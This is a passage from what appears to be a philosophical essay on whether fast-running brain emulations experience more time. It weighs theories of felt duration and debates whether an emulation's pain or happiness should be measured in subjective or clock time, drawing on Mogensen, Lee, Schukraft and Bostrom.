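On this account, how long a clock second feels to a kilo-em depends on its body. If it has a virtual body that moves as fast as it thinks, it has a thousand times as many possible actions per clock second as a human. In a human-sized robot, it would perceive only about as many possible movements per clock second as a human does. If only bodily movements count, that second should feel about as long to it as to a human, which is hard to believe when it contains 17 minutes of thought. Prosser could avoid the problem by counting shifts of attention as actions, but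 that would bring his account very close to Arstila's.

### Counting moments of experience

The philosopher Merino-Rajme (2014) defends a modern version of von Baer's idea that people measure time in moments of experience. On her view, as Mogensen explains it, whatever a person experiences within a single moment seems to take one unit of time, so an event's felt length is the number of such moments it fills.

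This account gives the clearest reason to think that a fast mind experiences more time. If a human has two moments of experience per second, her emulation at k = 1,000 has two thousand per second, whether it is in a virtual room or watching a wall clock. This is true even if the kilo-em doesn't notice them. Merino-Rajme thinks people keep a rough count of their moments, but Mogensen says the theory could work without a count, since a person whose moments became shorter might instead notice that she could see finer detail in fast movements.

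The account works only if experience comes in separate moments, and there is some evidence that vision does. A turning wheel can seem to spin backwards on film because the camera records it at intervals. Some people see the same illusion when they look directly at a spinning disc in steady light, which suggests that vision also samples at intervals.

Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, looked for such intervals with a display of vertical lines. A central line is followed by pairs of lines farther and farther out, so that viewers see two streams moving apart. If the lower half of one line is slightly left or right of its upper half, the whole stream seems to have that shift. Two opposite shifts close together in time cancel out, and viewers can't report either one, even when they try. This happened to everyone when the shifts were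 290 milliseconds apart and to about half the viewers at 450 milliseconds.

The key test used three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two combined, but viewers could still report the third, which came only 160 milliseconds after the second. The brain seems to collect information in a window that opens when the display begins and lasts up to 450 milliseconds, and then to open another. If vision blended whatever was close together in time, the last two shifts should have combined. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, found that even flashing an unrelated shape during the display did not break a window.

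If felt duration were a count of these windows, a viewer whose windows last 290 milliseconds would experience about 55 percent more time during a film than one whose windows last 450 milliseconds, which would be surprising. Window length may also vary within one person. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* (2022) describes a computer model of attention in which the length depends on how long a run of striking stimuli lasts.

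Herzog himself explains perceived duration differently. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) proposes that the brain works out an object's features unconsciously and then presents them all at once. Duration is one of these features, much like colour, so a single percept can include the information that a flash was short, and nobody has to count windows to see it. In a fast virtual room, a kilo-em's percepts would contain the same information about a flash as a human's would.

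Brain recordings don't settle when an experience happens either. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people watching a similar display. The recordings showed when each shift had appeared, even though the viewers couldn't perceive the shifts separately. A later pattern, after about 400 to 600 milliseconds, differed between correct and incorrect reports. Menétrey and colleagues warn that this pattern may reflect the decision about what to report, and that a brain signal need not occur at the same time as the experience. An experimenter who could read every simulated neuron in an emulation would face the same problem.

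### Speeding up a brain rhythm

Some researchers link moments of perception to the alpha rhythm, a wave of brain activity that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. As Mogensen reports, Mioni and colleagues (2020) passed weak alternating currents through volunteers' scalps to speed up or slow this rhythm. The volunteers, who had learned a standard duration, judged whether a new stimulus lasted equally long. They judged stimuli to last longer when the rhythm was sped up and shorter when it was slowed.

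This experiment comes closest to speeding up part of a mind, but it measured people's estimates of duration. The brain may use the rhythm as a clock, in which case a faster rhythm would change a person's estimate without changing how long the stimulus felt.

An emulation would show a much larger version of the same effect. Suppose it learns the length of a half-second tone at human speed, then moves to k = 2 and hears the tone again through a microphone. It will judge the tone to be about twice as long as before. All the accounts of felt duration allow for this result, so it wouldn't show which is right.

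### Flicker and the resolution of sight

The flicker-fusion threshold is the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Mogensen gives figures for several species.

| Species | Flicker threshold | Relative to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 60 Hz | 1 |
| Pied flycatcher, a small bird | 146 Hz | 2.4 |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 Hz | 3.3–5.8 |
| Kilo-em with a perfect camera | about 60,000 Hz | 1,000 |

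The kilo-em's figure follows from its speedup, and the camera would have to be extremely fast. In a virtual room running at its own speed, the kilo-em would still see a light as steady if it flashed more than 60 times per subjective second.

The flicker threshold measures how finely an animal can divide what it sees, which need not match how fast it thinks or how long anything feels. A flycatcher's threshold therefore doesn't show that it lives through 2.4 days in each of ours. Human hearing separates events much more finely than human sight does, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in sounds than in pictures. The threshold also can't be a simple count of moments, because sixty flashes a second is one every 17 milliseconds, and more than twenty of those intervals fit into a single window of 450 milliseconds.

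An emulation shows the difference between sight and thought even more clearly. A kilo-em that watches the world through an ordinary camera, at 60 frames a second, sees each frame for nearly 17 subjective seconds. It could not detect flicker any better than a human using the same camera, but it would have a thousand times as many thoughts between frames. Flicker thresholds show that animals' senses run at different rates, but not whether the rest of their minds do too. In an emulation, the whole mind runs faster.

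### If experience is continuous

Nobody has shown that experience comes in separate moments. White (2018) reviewed the evidence and found it unpersuasive, and Mogensen argues that even sudden changes in what people experience don't imply gaps in experience itself. Similarly, a liquid crystal screen changes its picture at intervals but shows a picture the whole time.

If a mind's experience is continuous, Mogensen sees three options: it has no number of separate experiences, infinitely many, or exactly one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. On the last option, an unbroken second and an unbroken eight hours would each count as one experience. Counting experiences would then give a human's day and her emulation's thousand days the wrong relative size, or no relative size at all.

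Counting the steps a computer takes doesn't help measure how much time an emulation experiences. Suppose a programmer halves the brain time that each step represents, from 0.1 to 0.05 milliseconds, and the emulation's thoughts stay the same. The number of steps doubles, but it would be strange if the emulation's day now felt twice as long.

The accounts also disagree about where the extra time should appear:

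| What felt duration depends on | Kilo-em in a fast virtual room | Kilo-em watching the human world |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of thought relative to events | Events feel as long as they do to a human | Events feel about 1,000 times as long |
| Amount of thought per clock second | 1,000 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| Number of separate moments | 1,000 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| Actions that seem possible | 1,000 times as many per clock second | Depends on the body |

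### Lee's argument that there is no such quantity

Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, argues that all attempts to measure how much time a mind experiences assume a property that doesn't exist. He calls this property phenomenal duration, the felt length of a stretch of experience, which would be part of the experience itself and measurable in principle.

Lee begins with illusions. If someone sees the same picture several times and then a different one, the different one seems to last longer, even if it doesn't. If experience had a single felt length, stretching it should stretch everything the person perceives at that moment. But when an odd sound seems longer, a light flickering at the same time doesn't seem to flicker more slowly. Sight and hearing could each have their own felt length, but Lee asks how many separate lengths a mind would then need.

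Lee's main argument concerns how the brain represents time. For a person to hear three notes as a tune, the brain has to combine signals that arrived one after another into a single representation of the sequence. Lee concludes that the person experiences the sequence all at once, in an experience that has no shorter experiences as parts, which he calls an atom. Each atom can present a note as long or short, but an hour of experience is only a series of atoms, and the series has no feel beyond that of the atoms in it. Atoms can overlap in time, so his view doesn't require experience to divide into separate, countable moments.

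Lee then considers whether the amount of information flowing through the mind could serve as felt length. He thinks not, because a mind with no internal clock could take in plenty of information without any sense of duration, and a mind with a good clock could sense duration without using the flow of information. Closing your eyes removes a great deal of information but doesn't make time speed up. Information may help the brain estimate time, as a landmark helps a walker estimate distance, but it isn't the felt length itself.

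That leaves how long an experience seems in retrospect, which depends on a later impression that can change or never form. Lee illustrates the result with two people, Quickly and Slowly, to whom the world seems to move at different rates. If both have a constant pain for five minutes, Slowly may judge it longer than Quickly does, but the pains are alike at every moment, so Lee finds no difference in the pains themselves. The same reasoning applies to five and fifteen minutes of constant pain in one person, since each moment of the shorter pain matches a moment of the longer one. Lee admits that this conflicts with common sense, but accepts it.

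A kilo-em would still have a thousand days of thoughts and memories after one clock day, and would sincerely say it had lived through them. Lee denies only that those days also contain an additional amount of felt time. His conclusion depends heavily on the claim that experiences of change have no smaller experiences as parts. Philosophers such as Dainton reject this claim. They think hearing a tune is a process that includes the experience of each note as a part. On that view, a stretch of experience could have a felt length of its own.

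But even that view doesn't imply that a kilo-em feels a thousand times as much. Some of its defenders hold that an experience of something as lasting a given time must itself last that long. On the strictest version, a kilo-em could not experience a virtual note as lasting one second, because its experience would be over in a millisecond. It would still hum along in time and say the note had lasted a second.

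Lee's film example comes close to the emulation's situation. Two viewers, Slowly and Quickly, watch the same two-hour film, but Quickly watches it at double speed. Their experiences could match scene by scene, although Quickly finishes in half the time. Neither could tell the speed of their experience from the experience itself, because speed is measured against clock time, which neither can feel.

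Asking an emulation how long its day had felt would not show whether a faster mind experiences more time. If its virtual room kept pace with it, the emulation would give the same answer at k = 1 and k = 1,000. If both changed speed together halfway through a conversation, it would have nothing unusual to report.

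## Whether a fast life counts for more

Suppose a conscious kilo-em has a steady headache for one hour of clock time. At k = 1,000, that hour contains a thousand subjective hours, or nearly six weeks. A human in the next room has an equally intense headache for the same clock hour. If a nurse can cure only one of them at the start of the hour, the choice depends heavily on whether the kilo-em faces one hour of pain or a thousand.

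The question is about welfare, meaning how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. The subjective view holds that a pain is bad in proportion to its subjective time, so the kilo-em's headache counts as a thousand hours of pain. The clock view goes by clock time and counts it as one hour. Both views can also count the dread and bad memories that six weeks of headache would leave behind, but they disagree about how bad the pain itself is.

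### The case for subjective time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) state the subjective view as the principle of subjective rate of time: wherever the duration of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They do not argue for the principle. They point out that familiar ethics gives little guidance because human brains all run at about the same speed, so nobody has had to choose between subjective and objective duration.

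Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle does not concern how long a pain seems to last. They treat a stimulant user's racing thoughts as a distorted perception of time, because the user's neurons probably still compute at about their usual speed.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the same idea to whole lives. They think that if a digital mind fits thousands of subjective years into a calendar year, what it gains by living longer should be measured in subjective years. A rich human can buy little extra life, but an emulation can pay to run faster and live through more before any given date. They add that this matters especially to people who think morality is about benefiting those who already exist, because speeding up an emulation gives the extra life to someone who already exists, while copying it may create new people.

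The subjective view is easier to accept for a whole life than for a headache, because an extra thousand hours of headache would add only more of the same pain. An extra thousand subjective years would have room for friendships, discoveries and changes of mind, and it would be odd to value them no more than one human year.

Some parts of welfare may not depend on speed. A reader of Mogensen's working paper on felt duration imagined two people with the same preferences and nearly the same lives over the same years, one of whom experiences time at twice the rate. If welfare is getting what one wants, the faster person's wish to marry, or to see less suffering in the world, isn't twice as important. The case for subjective time is therefore strongest for pleasures and pains, which seem to matter because of how they feel.

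Jason Schukraft argues for this in a 2020 report on how animals experience time, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Two people can receive the same electric shock and feel different amounts of pain. Morally, the strength of the current matters only because of the pain each person feels. If intensity should be measured as the subject feels it, Schukraft sees no reason to measure duration differently. He concludes that the badness of a pain is its felt intensity multiplied by its felt duration.

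In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper for a wider audience, Mogensen replies that the analogy doesn't support giving moral weight to subjective time. If someone touches a hot stove, the time her hand spends on the stove differs from the time the burning sensation lasts, just as the stove's heat differs from the sensation's intensity. We should care about the sensation in both cases, but a clock can measure how long it lasts. The analogy would support subjective time only if we should care about how intense a sensation seems as opposed to how intense it is, and he doubts that this distinction makes sense.

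Mogensen's reply seems right. The analogy shifts attention from the stove to the pain, which both views already measure. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics master's thesis that defends the subjective view, also finds the analogy incomplete. Duration, unlike intensity, seems to determine how much of an experience there is, so the two may need separate arguments.

A simple argument for the clock view starts from this idea of amount. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) notes that a ten-minute pain can be described as ten one-minute pains in a row. Ten pains are worse than five, so ten minutes must be worse than five, however long they feel. The post rejects this argument because more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here the rate of experience differs. The argument also gives no reason to count in clock time rather than subjective time, since the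 kilo-em's hour can be divided into either 3,600 pains of one clock second or 3.6 million pains of one subjective second.

### Whether faster thought makes a pain worse

Mogensen's main argument is about felt duration. He takes the leading accounts of what makes time seem slow and asks whether the factor that varies in each could make a pain worse.

Arstila and Phillips argue that time drags when a person's thoughts run fast compared with the events around her. Suppose two patients have equally intense toothache for one clock minute, but one thinks faster. Mogensen sees no reason to call the faster thinker's pain worse. Thinking faster might lead her to dwell on the pain or expect a disaster, but that would make the pain more intense, and the question is only about duration. He suggests that felt duration seemed important only because nobody had said clearly what it was.

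This argument is convincing about the toothache because only the patient's thoughts speed up, while the processes that produce her pain run at their usual pace. In a kilo-em, those processes also run a thousand times faster, so during a clock hour of headache it goes through a thousand times as much of whatever a brain does when it is in pain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant their principle for this case and had already set racing thoughts aside. So the argument gives a good reason not to multiply the suffering of a frightened driver for whom time seems to slow down, but it doesn't show that the kilo-em has only one hour of pain.

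*The Subject in Subjective Time* argues that the pace of thought still matters. On this view, welfare is good or bad only for somebody, and a change in subjective time changes how much welfare a given amount of subject receives. The thesis acknowledges that this view runs into difficulty if a person is nothing more than her experiences, because there is then no separate amount of subject to compare them with.

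### Finer moments and denser bursts

On the other account, a pain feels longer if it fills more moments of experience. Mogensen asks why dividing the same pain into more moments should make it worse, and finds two possible explanations.

One reason a fast life might count for more is that someone with shorter moments of experience feels peaks that longer moments blur together. Some philosophers think the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a throbbing pain alternates evenly between intensities of 2 and 8. Someone who feels each throb suffers an average badness of (4 + 64)/2 = 34. Someone whose longer moments blur the throbs into a constant 5 suffers a badness of 25, so the sharper perception makes the pain 36 percent worse.

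As Mogensen concedes, nobody has shown that blurred pain feels like the average of its peaks and troughs. The explanation also doesn't apply to steady pain, and it wouldn't apply to most emulations. If a kilo-em's headache arises within its own simulated brain, the throbbing speeds up along with its perception, so it perceives no extra detail.

The other explanation supposes that pain comes in short bursts, separated by gaps of unconsciousness too brief to notice. Let each burst last x milliseconds and each gap y. Pain then fills a share x/(x + y) of the clock time. If time slows down because the gaps shrink while the bursts keep their length, more of each hour fills with pain. The most that can happen is that the gaps vanish and pain fills the whole hour, which makes it worse by a factor of

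**(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x**

With bursts of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 40, the limit is a factor of five. A factor of a thousand would need gaps 999 times as long as the bursts, which would mean that humans are conscious for only a thousandth of their waking lives. Nobody knows whether such gaps exist or how long they would be. Mogensen also points out that, on this explanation, the denser pain is worse because it occupies more clock time, so pain is still being measured by the clock.

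For an emulation, even this limit is too generous. It assumes that the bursts stay the same length, but a speedup that applies to every process shortens bursts and gaps alike. The share of time filled with pain becomes

(x/k) / (x/k + y/k) = x/(x + y)

which is the same as before. If only conscious clock time counts, a kilo-em's hour of headache is exactly as bad as the human's, whatever the values of x and y.

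### Simone's life at different speeds

The strongest support for the subjective view comes from a thought experiment in which one life is replayed at several speeds. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, down to the molecules, from her birth to her death. People later use the recording to simulate her life on computers. Some runs take decades and others less than an hour, which for an eighty-year life means a k of at least 700,000. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that each run produces a conscious person who has all of Simone's experiences.

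Many people then reason as follows:

1. Every run feels the same from the inside, and nobody living through one could tell how fast it was going.
2. So Simone's pleasures and pains contribute the same welfare in every run.
3. The runs differ enormously in clock time but not in subjective time.
4. So subjective time is the right measure of how long her pleasures and pains last.

Mogensen accepts that the conclusion is plausible if step 2 is true, but he denies that step 1 gives us reason to believe step 2. He considers two ways to connect the two steps.

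The more obvious way is to claim that experiences nobody could tell apart must be equally good or bad. Vacchablogga relies on a similar principle, that experiences have the same value if they feel exactly the same. Mogensen asks how to compare two experiences that take different amounts of time. If we match them by the clock, they are easy to tell apart, because after ten minutes Simone may be a teenager in a fast run but is still a newborn in a slow one. If we match them by subjective time, they are indistinguishable, but we have already assumed that subjective time is what matters.

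To avoid choosing, a defender could say that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any way at all to pair their moments so that the subject can't tell the members of a pair apart. Mogensen's counterexample is a mind that does nothing but feel a steady pain, with no memory beyond the last few milliseconds. In one case it exists for one second, and in the other for two. The rule

**f(t) = 2t**

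pairs each moment t of the short pain with a moment of the long one. The moment at 0.3 seconds goes with the one at 0.6, for example, and every moment in either pain has exactly one partner. The two members of each pair feel the same, so the pains count as indistinguishable. But the two-second pain is surely worse.

The example shows that indistinguishable experiences can differ in value, unless one accepts Lee's conclusion that the length of a constant pain makes no difference to how bad it is. But it doesn't favour the clock view, because the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, so the longer pain is also twice as long in subjective time. Twice as much also happens in whatever produces the longer pain, whereas the same amount happens in both runs of Simone's life. A defender of the subjective view can therefore give up the claim about indistinguishability and say that the runs are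 equally good because the same mental process occurs in each.

Mogensen also responds to a version of that reply based on computation. The standard abstract model of a computer, the Turing machine, specifies which state follows which but not how long each state lasts. If a mind is a computation of this kind, the argument goes, clock time can't matter to it. He answers that the model simply leaves time out, which isn't evidence that time is unimportant. Critics of computational theories of mind have long treated this omission as a defect, because thinking takes time, and defenders usually respond by adding assumptions about how long each operation takes.

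This is a fair criticism of the argument from Turing machines, but an emulation's model leaves out much less. It includes the relative timing of every signal and omits only how long the machine takes to run each step.

The reader who raised the point about preferences also gave an example without computers, in which two identical brains go through the same physical events, but one does so twice as fast. The reader thinks that any plausible theory would give the two brains' experiences the same value. Mogensen replied that a theory which leaves out the speed is still incomplete, since experience does unfold in time. When asked what such a theory would fail to explain, he named only the fact that experience unfolds in time. He also said he wasn't arguing that the two brains differ in value, only that a common reason for thinking they don't is a bad one. The example therefore still gives the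 subjective view some support, though it rests on intuition.

### Idle processors

A commenter on Mogensen's summary objects to the way he describes the slow runs. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps, but signals still travel through the chip at the same speed. Suppose the signals need one nanosecond for each step. In a fast run a new step begins every nanosecond, and in a slow run every thousand nanoseconds. The slow run takes a thousand times as long, but the chip is active for the same total time in both. If nothing is experienced during the waits, as in dreamless sleep, the slow run contains no extra pleasure or pain.

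Someone who holds the clock view could accept this, because on that view, only time that an experience fills counts. Someone could instead argue that the experience continues while the chip waits, because the chip still stores the mind's state, just as a picture stays on a screen between updates. But a paused emulation's state is also stored. If storage were enough, pausing an emulation for a century at the moment it stubbed its toe would give it a century of pain, which is very hard to believe.

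So the objection succeeds for minds that run slowly because they are often idle. A retired milli-em, for example, might run on a shared processor in short bursts that total 3.6 seconds per clock hour. If it has a headache for that hour, supporters of both views can agree that it suffers for 3.6 seconds.

The kilo-em is a harder case because its chips are always busy, so a cut in their idle time can't explain its speed. It runs faster because it has more processors, which shorten each neuron's wait between updates but not the updates themselves. If we add up the active time of all the neurons, the kilo-em's clock hour contains a thousand times as much as an hour at human speed. But a defender of the clock view can answer that a headache belongs to a whole mind, and that some part of the mind is active throughout the hour at either speed. Nobody has a theory that settles whether a mind is idle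 when most of its neurons are waiting for their next update. The objection also doesn't cover hardware whose signals are themselves slower, such as a brain.

### Moments that can be counted

The rule f(t) = 2t works only if a pain has infinitely many moments. If experience comes in separate moments, a two-second pain has twice as many as a one-second pain at the same speed, so some of its moments have no partner in the shorter pain. Two runs of Simone's life would still pair off, because they would have the same number of moments. An emulation advances in steps, which may suggest that its experience also comes in separate moments.

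Answering commenters, Mogensen points out that moments of experience need not correspond to a computer's steps or to any smallest unit of physical time, so the reply remains possible but unproven. Even if experience is countable, that doesn't automatically favour subjective time. One commenter, who believes that time comes in tiny units, describes a mind with only two states, 0 for unconscious and 1 for conscious. Its history 0, 1, 0, 1 contains two conscious states. At half speed, it spends twice as many units of time in each state, so its history becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which contains four conscious states, and the commenter counts twice as much welfare. Counting therefore supports the subjective view only if it counts the mind's steps, since counting units of physical time supports the clock view.

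Another commenter asks what would follow if every experience were a series of instants of zero length with gaps between them. The clock time filled with pain would then be zero for everyone, and the only way to compare pains would be to count the instants. Mogensen calls this an interesting objection that he needs to think about more. Such experiences would defeat the clock view, but no known process in a brain or a computer is instantaneous.

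Another objection is that the pairing argument proves too much. The same kind of rule pairs every number between 0 and 1 with a number between 0 and 2, but nobody would call those ranges indistinguishable for that reason, so the definition of indistinguishable pains may also be too loose. Mogensen replies that his definition requires more than a pairing, because the subject must also be unable to tell the paired moments apart. This answers the comparison with numbers, but the commenter could still insist that a proper definition should take length into account. They would then have to say whether to measure length by the clock or by subjective time, which was the original question.

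### How likely it is that speed matters

Schukraft estimated a chance of about 70 percent that species differ in their rate of experience in ways that matter morally. He thought the fastest rate is probably at most a hundred times the slowest, with humans near the middle, and that songbirds and honeybees may have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as we do. Mogensen suggests a chance of 10 to 30 percent, though he calls his view neither stable nor especially well considered. On his estimate, the sharp-eyed pied flycatcher should get less weight than Schukraft gives it, and the leatherback turtle, which can't see flicker above 15 Hz, should get more.

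The two estimates partly answer different questions. In the body of his report, Schukraft defines the 70 percent as the chance that some animals experience time at least twice as fast as others for at least half of their waking lives. This is a claim about how animals' minds work, and he largely assumes that such differences matter morally. Mogensen says he is more sceptical than Schukraft only about whether the differences matter, not about whether they exist. If he shares the 70 percent, his figures imply a roughly 14 to 43 percent chance that a difference in rate matters, given that one exists. This range is more useful for emulations, because we would already know that a kilo-em runs faster than a human.

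Turning such a probability into a decision is harder than it looks. Suppose the nurse gives the subjective view a 20 percent chance. Taking the human's hour of headache as one unit, she values the kilo-em's at

0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 201 units

and treats the kilo-em first without hesitation. A kilo-em nurse with the same doubts might take a kilo-em's clock hour of headache as the unit. The human's hour is then worth a thousandth of a unit on the subjective view and a whole one on the clock view, or

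0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 0.8 units

on average. This nurse would also treat the kilo-em first, but would think its headache only 1.25 times as bad. The two nurses agree on every fact and probability. Without a reason to prefer one unit, even a small chance that the subjective view is true doesn't justify giving fast minds hundreds of times the weight.

### How much welfare money buys

The two views also give different advice to somebody who wants to pay for happy lives. If cost is proportional to speed, a subjective hour costs the same amount, C, at any k, and a clock hour costs C × k. Let a happy hour be worth w. The welfare that each unit of money buys is then

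- on the subjective view, w/C
- on the clock view, w/(C × k)

Speed makes no difference on the subjective view, while the clock view gives the advantage to the slowest minds. Storage costs change this only a little. The table uses the earlier prices of $40,000 an hour for computing at human speed and $55 an hour for storage.

| Speedup factor k | Cost per clock hour | Subjective hours for $1 million | Clock hours for $1 million |
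|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | $95 | 10.5 | 10,500 |
| 1 | $40,055 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | $40 million | 25 | 0.025 |

Shulman and Bostrom list speed among the ways digital minds could turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans. Speed lets one individual use a great deal of money without running out of time, but the table suggests that a fast emulation gets no more welfare from each dollar than the same emulation would at human speed. It would get less at speeds high enough that cost rises faster than speed.

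This neutrality does not count against the subjective view. A thousand copies at human speed take as much computation to run as one mind at k = 1,000, and on that view both have the same total welfare if their subjective hours are equally happy.

The clock view has stranger results. Suppose a donor can run an emulation so slowly that it has one second of happiness in a century. This would cost about $48 million, nearly all of it for storage. The same money would give an emulation at human speed fifty happy days, but on the clock view the single second counts as a hundred years of happiness, over 700 times as valuable as the fifty days. A defender of the view can avoid this result by counting only active time if the slow emulation is paused for most of the century, but not if its hardware runs slowly without a break.

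On the clock view, an unpleasant experience does less harm if it runs faster. Suppose a thousand copies must each do one subjective hour of miserable work. Their owner can run them all together at human speed for one clock hour, which is a thousand hours of misery on the clock view. Or the owner can use the same machines to run the copies one after another at k = 1,000. Each copy then finishes in 3.6 seconds, so the whole job still takes an hour, but the total is one hour of misery. The cost is the same and every copy has the same thoughts and feelings in the same order, yet on the clock view the second schedule prevents 99.9 percent of the harm.

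This counts against the clock view. A defender can reply, as Mogensen does about Simone, that welfare may differ even when nobody notices. But in his example, twice as much happens in a two-second pain as in a one-second pain, whereas here the same amount happens under either schedule.

Mogensen finds the clock view more plausible than it first appears, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. He also gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of time matters fundamentally, and that longer pains are worse for some reason other than their length. One candidate is the amount of pain-producing activity in the mind, which would explain why two seconds of pain are worse than one and why the owner's schedule makes no difference to the thousand copies. By that measure, the kilo-em with the headache faces a thousand hours of pain.
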